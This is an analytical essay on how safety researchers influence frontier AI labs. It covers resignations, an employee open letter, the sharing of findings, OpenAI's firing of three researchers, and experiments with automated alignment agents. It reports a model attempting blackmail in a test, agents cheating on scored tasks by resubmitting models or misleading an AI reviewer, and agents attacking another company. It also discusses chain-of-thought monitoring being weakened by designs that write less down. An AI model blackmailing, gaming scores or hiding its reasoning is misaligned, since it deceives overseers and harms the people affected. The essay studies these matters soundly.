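Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February, the month the company dropped its pledge. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) places his exit among several at the leading labs within about a week. Sharma left to pursue poetry and warned that the world was in peril from AI and other crises. He wrote that he had seen how hard it was for him and the company to let values govern actions. He didn't ask Anthropic to reverse any particular decision, so nobody could tell from its later behaviour whether he had succeeded.

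Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pre-training (the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data) rather than safety. He had moved to Anthropic earlier in the year partly because of its reputation for safety, and he found its efforts sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. But he had come to think that no company could responsibly build AI beyond human ability unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down.

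Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that Coxon urged researchers at the labs to "call for different conditions". He also wanted labs to agree on a pace, and thought preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable. According to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, which translates his posts at length, he thought many people at OpenAI hadn't really taken in the danger, while those at Anthropic understood it well but raced anyway because they believed nobody else would behave responsibly.

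If Coxon is right, one more worried researcher might change what her colleagues believe at OpenAI. At Anthropic, most of her colleagues would already agree with her about the danger, and she couldn't remove the competitors they cite as their reason for continuing. Her best hope there might be to persuade them that an agreement with rivals is possible, which Coxon was optimistic about. But he was comparing the companies from personal experience, and he had been at Anthropic for less than a year.

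Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, a leader of Anthropic's alignment science work, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. The reply shows that Anthropic's staff can express such views openly, but not whether managers act on them.

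It is hard to find a decision that Coxon's exit changed. Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown that month, but he had already signed a letter on the subject in July. Four days before Coxon resigned, lawmakers behind three state AI laws had also asked the labs to agree on a pace, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). According to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, Coxon accepted that leaving wouldn't slow the race on its own and hoped to add one more insider's voice to the warnings.

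### "Pacing the Frontier"

The letter that Amodei signed, "Pacing the Frontier", is the largest collective effort by lab employees to change how fast AI develops. It appeared on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and had 1,224 a day later. The signatories warned that AI systems may soon automate AI research, and that their abilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, but asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow frontier AI development.

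Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count of signatures on the first evening, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn.

| Employer | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic's larger share may mean that its staff worry more, but its chief executive and several co-founders had signed, which made signing safe and perhaps expected. OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer signed too, and both companies endorsed the letter. The day after the letter appeared, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

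There was so much agreement from the top that the letter can't show whether employees can influence their managers. The signatories also asked for something only governments could provide. Mowshowitz supports the letter, but he also thinks the labs are "massively underinvesting" in alignment and would benefit from moving resources into it. The signatories could have asked their own employers to do that, perhaps by committing a fixed share of computing power and publishing accounts of its use. A lab could have agreed without waiting for the US government or its rivals, and outsiders could have checked whether it had done so.

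The letter's mild wording probably helped to attract signatures. Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that expects advanced AI to be catastrophic, called it "softpedaling". He welcomed the admission that society might need to buy time, though he thought the words "may need" were evasive. He objected more strongly to the phrase "To realize AI's potential", which he thought made an extreme danger sound like a good thing that needed a little extra care. Mowshowitz agreed with some of this but thought fewer people would have signed a more strongly worded letter. Even the least worried signatory has to accept the wording of a joint letter, so a letter with many signatures may contain only a weak demand.

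An earlier letter would be a better test of whether employees can influence their employers. Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist American military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies were reportedly negotiating at the time to accept an arrangement that Anthropic had refused. The employees wanted something that managers might not, and researchers could compare the final contracts with the employees' requests.

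The White House Accord, which six companies signed two months after the letter "Pacing the Frontier", contains no limit on speed. The signatories of the letter wanted tools that would take much longer than two months to build, so this doesn't mean the letter failed. They can fairly claim to have made preparing for a slowdown a respectable idea. Before July, a politician who proposed it could expect the industry to call it unrealistic, and now she can quote the industry's chief scientists. But the letter appeared only days after news of the attack on Hugging Face, which probably explains part of that change. The signatories also made no threat, unlike the OpenAI employees who got Altman reinstated in 2023.

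### The people nobody hears from

Newspapers report resignations much more often than objections that managers accept. Suppose the safety staff at one lab raise fifty serious objections in a year. Managers accept forty, and four people resign over the other ten. At a second lab, managers accept only five of fifty objections, and four people also resign. Outsiders see four resignations at each lab and would judge the two labs equally unresponsive.

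Safety staff also leave for reasons other than protest. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Heidecke, Achiam, the ethics head Chloé Bakalar and the former safety team leader Sandhini Agarwal among those who left that summer. But it also covers executives who left other parts of the company, and The Next Web cites a count of twelve executive departures that year. SignalFire's figures suggest that about a third of OpenAI's recruits leave within two years. At that rate, a safety team of thirty new recruits would lose about ten people in two years even if all of them approved of what the company was doing.

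Some of safety staff's failures to change a lab's decisions also stay hidden, while labs announce the pauses they are proud of. According to The Hill, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic wrote in 2024 that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns to anyone except the companies, and six of them signed anonymously. Someone who loses an argument at a lab and stays may say nothing for years, because she wants to win the next one or because her shares haven't vested.

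Resignations can also reduce dissent within a lab. If the most worried researchers leave first, managers hear fewer objections, which may look like a sign that the lab has become safer. The lab could even hire replacements so quickly that its safety headcount rises while its managers become less willing to listen. Anthropic's large safety team is also poor evidence that such teams make labs careful, because the company's founders cared about safety before they hired the team. Their concern may explain both the hiring and whatever caution the company has shown.

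Outside evaluators who work inside a lab, as Anthropic has promised to allow, could collect better evidence. They could record what safety staff recommend before each major release, what managers had planned until then, and what the lab does in the end. To protect commercial secrets, they might publish only the totals, after a year's delay. If the totals showed that one lab had accepted forty objections and another five, a researcher with offers from both would know where managers listen more to safety staff.

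## How far safety findings travel from one lab to another

A safety researcher whose managers ignore her can still make AI safer if another lab uses her findings. The more freely findings spread, the less it matters where she works. In the layered version of the four-researcher example, full sharing made location irrelevant. If a lab keeps its findings to itself, every other lab has to repeat the work.

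Sharing also gives each lab a reason to wait for the others. Suppose a better way to catch disobedient AI agents would cost £6 million to develop and be worth £8 million to each of three labs. If labs keep such methods secret, all three will develop it, and their combined gain is £24 million minus £18 million, or £6 million. If they share, one lab can do the work for everyone, and the combined gain rises to £18 million. But each lab would rather be one of the two that pay nothing, so all three may wait and end up without the method. A lab can rely on others' work only up to a point, because it needs staff who understand a published method well enough to use it.

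### Methods, know-how, tools and decisions

Published methods spread most easily between labs. In October 2023, Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which used a sparse autoencoder to interpret a very small language model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, many of them recognisable to a person, such as Arabic text. By June 2024, OpenAI had trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind soon released more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models. Not all the credit belongs to Anthropic, because an independent group had published a similar method a few weeks before *Towards Monosemanticity*.

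Labs can also learn from each other's disappointing results. In March 2025, DeepMind's interpretability researchers reported that sparse autoencoders were worse than a much simpler technique at detecting harmful requests, and that the team was giving them lower priority. Other labs could read this before spending more on the approach.

The autoencoders themselves hardly transfer, because each one that DeepMind released fits a particular part of a particular model. A lab that wants to inspect a different model can use the method in the published papers, but it still has to pay for the computing power to train its own autoencoders.

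Unpublished know-how is harder to pass on than a method, and a short description of a test can leave out details that determine the result. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it described a test in which the model tried to blackmail a fictional person. Scale AI's *I'm Afraid I Can't Let You Do That* describes a similar test that Scale tried before Anthropic had released its methodology, with notably different results. Claude recognised the scenario as a test, partly because the fictional company was called TechCorp, and still recognised it after Scale changed all the names. Claude stopped mentioning a test only after Scale added dull emails about IT problems and made the incriminating ones subtler. The two tests also differed in other ways. For example, Anthropic's model operated a computer desktop, while Scale's only handled text.

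A safety decision at one lab doesn't make other labs' models safer. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, protected people only from that model. Xu's argument for placing researchers at neglected labs is therefore strongest for people who influence decisions. Researchers who invent methods can help those labs from elsewhere, as long as their employers let them publish.

### What gets published, and by whom

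In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) started with every main-track paper accepted between 2020 and 2025 at ten conferences, four on machine learning, three on language processing and three on AI ethics. This gave 69,290 papers with usable abstracts. A language model screened the titles and abstracts and picked out 3,172 papers that might be mainly about safety, leaning towards including borderline papers. A second model then kept the 2,182 in which safety was the main goal or as important as any other.

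Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Of these, 35% are about interpretability, 19% about red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and 18% about alignment training. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, are about scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risks or ways to control a model that misbehaves.

Researchers do more work on those dangers than a survey of conferences shows, because labs report many of their tests for dangerous capabilities in the documents they release with new models. The survey also misses *Towards Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic published on its own website. The total of 2,182 is approximate. When another model repeated the final selection on a sample, it made the same choices 85% of the time, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. One of the researchers reviewed 34 disagreements and preferred the original model's choice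 in 29.

Silva collected the data to show that safety research neglects harm to Black communities, and none of the 2,182 abstracts mentions such harm. This is partly because the definition of safety leaves most work on bias to ethics, though Silva also found that papers focused on race seldom use the vocabulary of safety. Only 0.8% of the safety papers in the survey use evidence from deployed systems. The labs hold most of that evidence, including records of what their agents did for customers, so outsiders may be missing much of what labs learn once a model is in use.

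The survey doesn't break the papers down by employer. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) had earlier found 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Few or none were about safety among many interacting agents, designs that are safe from the start, or "model organisms", which are models trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them. The think tank that published the report, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, didn't expect companies' incentives to work on these topics to grow much. That forecast looks wrong for interacting agents, now that hundreds of OpenAI's agents have attacked another company together. The data were also incomplete. In the comments on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), which shared the mapping, a reader who knew the area said it missed about half of DeepMind's papers on one kind of interpretability.

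*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers generative AI research more broadly and counts 969 papers from Google and DeepMind combined, 64 from OpenAI and 62 from Anthropic. In safety and reliability research, other researchers cited each of the three far more often than they cited leading universities. Citations show that people read the work, but they don't show whether another lab adopted it. Companies and universities also appear to have published less in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind. If that continued, where a researcher works would matter more, but one year's change is weak evidence of a trend.

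### Trade secrets and security

A lab may keep a finding to itself because sharing it would help competitors. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's design and training method, and gave competition and safety as reasons. Even labs that are friendly with each other can have good security reasons to keep a finding from the public. If a lab published exactly how it detects requests for help with biological weapons, people could use the description to avoid detection.

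Labs can share safety findings privately. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced an agreement for its members to share information. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* lists the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI isn't on the list, so private warnings may never reach it. Very little is public about how the arrangement works, so outsiders can't judge how much the members tell one another.

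In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models behaved as well as its own or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. Each lab learned about faults that its own tests might have missed, without having to explain how it built its models. Such tests are easier to apply to another lab's models than sparse autoencoders are, because they need only a model's answers. The models tested were already on sale, and testing a rival's unreleased model would be more useful but would also reveal how far ahead the rival was.

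Outside evaluators could carry lessons between labs if the labs let them. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and broad access to its internal systems, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data or the models' internal design. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Evaluators with the least access, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need approval to publish. These restrictions might prevent an evaluator from telling one lab how another solved the same problem.

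### The dismissals at OpenAI

A model's architecture can be both a trade secret and a safety issue. Many recent models write out their reasoning in a "chain of thought" before they answer or act. Reading it can help explain why an agent misbehaved, and OpenAI's researchers used chains of thought to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led a paper that urged developers to preserve their ability to read models' reasoning. Its authors included leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta.

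By the summer of 2026, people at the labs were discussing designs that could reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking developers not to adopt these designs, and Balesni and others wrote a similar one inside OpenAI. Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and sent him a version without company secrets, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation reprinted by Hindustan Times. In September, a news site reported that OpenAI's Astra used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report confused, but the company began looking for the source of the leak.

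Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Balesni, Korbak and their colleague Jasmine Wang. According to the *Journal*'s first report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. In a statement reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI said that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising concerns. It did not say what the information was.

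The three deny sharing company secrets with outsiders and give different reasons for their dismissals in posts collected by Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, although he was the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation. Balesni says he was accused of talking too much to outside safety groups. Wang says the only reason she heard was that she had opened an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she says she had asked to have it removed and reported the mistake within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the company had no problem with the access itself.

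The Associated Press reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. Outsiders can't tell whether he is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence, and giving different explanations for the three firings doesn't prove that any explanation is false.

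The dismissals could reduce sharing even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. A researcher who doesn't know which conversation might get her fired will probably have fewer conversations. Korbak says former colleagues have become afraid to talk to outside groups, though he is not a neutral witness. The three asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with such groups. Clear rules would help staff who want to share a safety problem without revealing a product secret, but not when the safety problem is itself the secret, as may be the case with Astra's design.

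### Competition law

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Labs run little risk of breaking it by telling each other about a new kind of attack. Agreeing to delay their next models is riskier, because a court could see the agreement as a way to restrict output, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight.

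There is little official guidance. The government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. A 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity still offers some reassurance, because it said firms could normally share technical information about threats, as opposed to prices, output or business plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers that a useful model for AI safety, but doubts that it settles whether labs may coordinate release dates or the pace of development.

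Several current and former officials think labs don't need an antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for one, because it could protect the big labs from new competitors. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Amodei requested a waiver that month for a different purpose, to let labs discuss joint limits on the pace of development (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

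Competition law is therefore a poor explanation for keeping an ordinary safety method secret. It may still discourage cautious companies from sharing, because a competitor can sue even if officials don't object, and defending a case is expensive even for a company that wins. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information on topics such as loss of control and cyber and biological threats. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports an attempt to pass an exemption as part of a larger bill.

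Ferguson's concern also has some basis. Members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing can use the company's Mythos model to look for security flaws, and can share what they learn. Companies outside the group get neither benefit. A lab that helps write a common safety standard could likewise choose one that its rivals will struggle to meet.

### Safety work that improves capability

Some safety methods spread partly because they make better products. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Jan Leike and Dario Amodei, published a way to train AI systems on human feedback, because they wanted AI to pursue goals that are hard to write down. People compare two examples of a system's behaviour and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and engineers then train the system to score well on those predictions. In 2022, OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 and found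 that people preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original, which had 175 billion. The company used the same approach for ChatGPT, and its rivals trained their chatbots in similar ways.

Remmelt argues that such gains make lab safety work harmful, and they also affect what labs share. A lab has reason to hide a safety method that improves its products, because other labs have a strong reason to copy it. It has less reason to hide one that only makes models safer, but competitors may not bother to adopt it.

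In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) examined whether standard safety tests measure anything besides general ability. They used a statistical method to combine each model's scores on ordinary capability tests into one number, based on the main pattern in the scores of dozens of models, and then calculated how closely each safety test tracked that number. Several tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge tracked it closely, so a lab could improve its results just by building a more capable model and call that safety progress. Scores on other tests, including some for bias and for telling users what they want to hear, did not rise with capability. A test of knowledge useful for making weapons found more capable models more dangerous because they had more of that knowledge.

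This study is about measurement and doesn't show that safety research makes models more capable. A truthfulness score may rise because a lab used more data and computing power, even if its safety team contributed nothing.

Later work found that safety training sometimes makes models less capable. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang and colleagues took models trained for step-by-step reasoning and trained them further to refuse harmful requests. The models became safer but worse at reasoning. Capability work can also help safety. Labs adopted chains of thought to solve harder problems, and safety researchers then found that they could use them to monitor agents.

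A lab could measure the effect of a safety method by training two otherwise identical copies of a model, one with the method and one without, and giving both the same capability tests. Labs presumably make comparisons like this before they adopt a method, but if they published the results, competitors would learn which methods are worth copying.

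## Whether people are still the scarce input to safety research

A lab can read about a rival's safety method for free, but it needs engineers to adapt the method, computing power and a suitable model to run it on. Original research also needs someone who knows which problems are worth solving. If one of these is missing, adding more of the others may achieve little. For example, a funder who pays for ten more researchers may get little extra research if they all have to wait for the same computers.

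The scarce input is the one that would add the most research if a team had one more unit of it. Suppose a team has ten researchers who each work 40 hours a week, and each project takes 35 hours to code and run experiments and 5 hours to choose the question and check the result. The team has enough computing power for 30 projects a week, but its researchers have time for only ten. It would finish one more project a week with another researcher, but no more with extra computing power.

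Now suppose AI agents take over the coding and experiments, so that each project needs only 5 hours of a person's time. Each person can handle eight projects a week and the team could handle 80, but its computers can run only 30. The team would need more computing power, rather than another researcher, to do more projects. But if the agents make mistakes that are hard to spot, each project might need 20 hours of a person's time. The team could then handle only 20 projects a week, and another researcher would add two, twice as many as before the team used agents.

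| | Human hours per project | Projects ten people can handle | Projects the computers can run | What one more researcher adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 40 | 10 | 30 | 1 |
| Agents, quick checks | 5 | 80 | 30 | 0 |
| Agents, slow checks | 20 | 20 | 30 | 2 |

Two experiments from the summer of 2026 suggest that AI agents need much less human help when a test can score their results automatically. This doesn't help a team that can't get the model it needs to study, or that chooses questions whose answers don't matter.

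### Research that a test can score

AI agents did well at correcting known faults in small language models, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner found in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They studied ten faults:

- agreeing with a user's false beliefs (sycophancy)
- obeying harmful requests in disguise (jailbreaks)
- following instructions hidden in data (prompt injection)
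- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source doesn't support (hallucination)
- social bias
- violating privacy
- exploiting a flawed measure of success (reward hacking)
- concealing uncertainty

For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and received a score. It could read the other agents' results before trying again. It was not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, and it never saw the test questions.

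A method's score on a test was how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed, so raising a model from 40 to 70 out of 100 scored 50%. Each fault had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the scores, which rewards similar progress on every test. Scores of 90% and 10% on two tests give a mean of 30%, and a zero on any test makes the mean zero. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents had never optimised for.

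Chen and his colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

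The study doesn't present this as a direct comparison, because the people submitted their ideas without seeing any scores, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods and learned from each result. Picking the best of the agents' 150 methods also inflates their score. If all 150 were equally good and random error typically moved each score by 3 points, the best score would be about 8 points too high. An error of that size is too small to explain the gap on deception, but the people's lack of feedback might explain a lot of it. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check that the model had kept its general abilities.

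That check was also fairly lenient. According to the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the check would miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. The models got worse at following instructions under all ten winning methods. Five of the drops were between 9.5 and 12 points, though all ten were within the margin of error. Some of the safety improvements may therefore have made the models less useful.

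Even so, people were not the scarce input for generating and testing methods. Five agents cost at most $960 for 48 hours, at $4 an hour each and not counting the GPUs, while one person cost $1,200 for eight hours. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results. But people had chosen the faults and checked the tests by hand, and the agents' methods stopped generalising when the agents had only one test to work with. For research like this, a good new test may be worth more than another person proposing methods.

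### Research that someone has to judge

The same model did badly when it had to decide what would count as a good answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. One was about how language models take on personas and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect when the character of the tabular data given to a model has changed. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and GPUs for experiments. The original authors then graded its paper as they would a conference submission.

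They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas. But the agents abandoned their most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours, based on small tests. One agent failed to build a detector and concluded that none could exist. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found, but the agents added caveats instead of designing better experiments.

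Both agents left more than half of their model credit unspent, so more computing power would probably have added little. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used up the $3,000 in just over two days and produced a similarly weak paper.

Two papers are a small sample, and the authors knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's leaders are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. Chen and Kirchner work at Anthropic, which sells the model that did well in their study. But these biases don't explain the whole difference, because the tasks were very different. In April 2026, Anthropic had reported another success for its agents, on the problem of training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one, which was also scored automatically.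 Nobody has measured how much safety research can be scored this way, and newer models may need less help with the research that can't be.

### Gan's model of computing power

If agents do more safety research, labs will need more computing power for it, and anyone who proposes a minimum share for safety has to decide who would get less. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* compares taking computing power from customers with taking it from capability research.

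The model starts with a lab using 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. It covers a single lab during the same dangerous period as the race model. At these shares, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe.

Taking computing power from customers worsens their service but doesn't slow research. Taking it from capability research delays better models, so customers lose out too. As in the race model, the delay gives safety research more time but also prolongs the danger from each model. On balance, at the shares Gan examines, taking a percentage point from capability research removes 25% more danger than taking one from customers.

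Which source of computing power involves the smaller loss depends on how customers would use the computers that capability research no longer needs after the dangerous period. If customers could use them all at once, they would lose a lot of service with each month of delay. The table below sets both the danger removed and the service lost to 100 for the case where customers give up the computing power.

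| Who gives up computing power | Danger removed | Service customers lose | Danger removed per unit of service lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use all the freed computers | 125 | 168 | 0.74 |
| Capability research, if customers can use none of them | 125 | 94 | 1.33 |

Customers and capability research are equally good sources of computing power if customers end up with 63.5% of it after the period. If customers would end up with more than that, it is better to take from them first, and otherwise from capability research. This threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. For example, if capability research started with more than 64% of computing power instead of 50%, it would be the better source however much customers could use later. Anthropic may already be in that position, because at least 73% of its spending on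 computing power in the first half of 2026 went on something other than paying customers. But that figure includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so the share for research alone may be below 64%.

Gan then lets customers lose 11.5% of the value of their service during the period, equivalent to about two months' service. That allows a constant safety share of 14.8% instead of 5%, which lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. If the lab instead puts more than a third of its computing power into safety at first and gradually returns to 5%, the risk falls to 51%. Early work reduces risk more for the same loss to customers because it reduces all the later danger, and because customers lose less when models are still weak. If the risk starts at 25%, the same approach reduces it to 14%.

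Like the race model's results, these come from a scenario and are not estimates of the real risk. The 50, 5 and 45% shares and the 75% starting risk are inputs. The model also leaves out researchers and has safety knowledge grow with time and computing power, so its results aren't evidence that computing power is scarcer than people. Even in the model, doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% makes knowledge grow only about a fifth faster. A lab with too few people to direct the extra work would gain less.

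### What labs have that outsiders lack

No direct figure has been found for computing power per safety researcher, inside or outside the labs, but Anthropic's accounts allow a rough guess. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* cites Anthropic's spending of $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, and its estimate that safety used about 6% of its research computing power in one week that year. If research took between half and three-quarters of the spending, safety's share was about $170 million to $250 million for the quarter. Even if Anthropic had 400 safety researchers, ten times McAleese's 2025 count, their computing power would cost roughly $2 million a year each, several times a typical salary.

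This guess would put safety's share of Anthropic's total computing power at 3% to 4.5%, far below the 20% of its existing supply that OpenAI once promised a single team. The guess could be badly wrong, because the 6% relies on best-effort labels for a single week. But if it is even roughly right, an outside group that matched Anthropic's salaries would still have only a fraction of the company's resources.

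Outsiders can rent computers if they have the money. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the leading labs probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, though their share may grow a lot within a few years. Some automated research is also cheap. Chen and colleagues ran 12 agents for a week on each of two larger public models. At $4 an hour per agent, that comes to about $8,000 per model before GPU costs. A university could afford that much for agents, and the code is public.

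Access to unreleased models is harder to buy. In one test, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on simulated safety tests, compared with 72% for the released model. Outsiders could not have run this experiment without access to Anthropic's early version. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, as a researcher because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

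As agents improve, outsiders without access to the newest models are at a disadvantage in two ways, because they can neither study those models nor use them to do research. The distribution of computing power and access may then matter more than where researchers work. For example, Xu's advice to join a neglected lab would do little good if the lab gave its safety team no computing power to run agents.

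### Judgement, checking and authority

Agents could also make good researchers scarcer, as in the example with slow checks. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), much important alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. On these tasks, agents may make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers could then release a dangerous model because a large body of convincing but mistaken research indicated it was safe. This could happen even if no agent tried to sabotage the work.

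Scored research needs checking too. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. In some, it trained on data made to resemble the tests or tried to mislead the AI reviewer. Another AI system caught the cheating, but the agents weren't trying very hard to hide it. Anthropic has found that teams of agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents do, so larger automated teams may need closer supervision.

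AI reviewers might take over some of the checking. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own reviewers never accepted a draft, and the human experts agreed with them. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Testing AI reviewers on both good and bad safety papers would show whether they can tell them apart. If they can, people will need to spend less time on each project, and computing power is more likely to be what limits safety research.

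Someone must also have the authority to act on the results. If agents report 80 faults a week, managers may have time to discuss only three. An experienced researcher who can pick the right three, and whom managers trust, could become more valuable as agents improve, while someone hired mainly to run experiments could become less valuable. But researchers often develop that judgement by running experiments. If agents take over the work that trainees learn from, fewer people may know how to check the growing number of results.

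## Proposals to change how much safety work is done and where

A foundation with $50 million for AI safety could train new researchers, persuade existing ones to move, or pay for findings that every lab can use. The best option depends on the problem. More researchers won't help a lab that ignores the ones it has, and moving researchers between employers won't help much if there are far too few researchers overall.

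### Grants and fellowships

The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping advanced AI under control. It opened in July 2025 with £15 million and offered up to £1 million per project. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among the first backers, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and had chosen its first 60 projects. Because the labs don't choose the projects, they can't easily steer the money towards their own products.

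Private foundations give similar sums. In February 2025, Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy) invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. At $200,000 per researcher per year, that would pay 200 people for a year, or a third of the technical FTEs in McAleese's count.

These grants are large for the field but small compared with what AI companies spend. The Alignment Project's £27 million (about $36 million) is roughly a sixth of what Anthropic may spend on computing power for safety research in one quarter. Grantees at universities also usually can't study unreleased models. A grant adds nothing if the researcher would have done the same work without it, and, as in the two-lab example, funding safety jobs regardless of which lab they are at can leave people at the lab where they do less good.

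Labs also fund trainees. Anthropic's fellows work on safety for about four months, and for 2026 it offered them $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing power. In April 2026, OpenAI announced its own Safety Fellowship for independent researchers, according to FoxxeLabs' *Frontier AI Labs Launch Coordinated Safety Fellowships as Reasoning Transparency Window Closes* (2026). Such programmes probably raise the total amount of safety work, but they also help the host recruit. More than 40% of Anthropic's first group of fellows later joined the company full-time.

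### Quotas and relabelling

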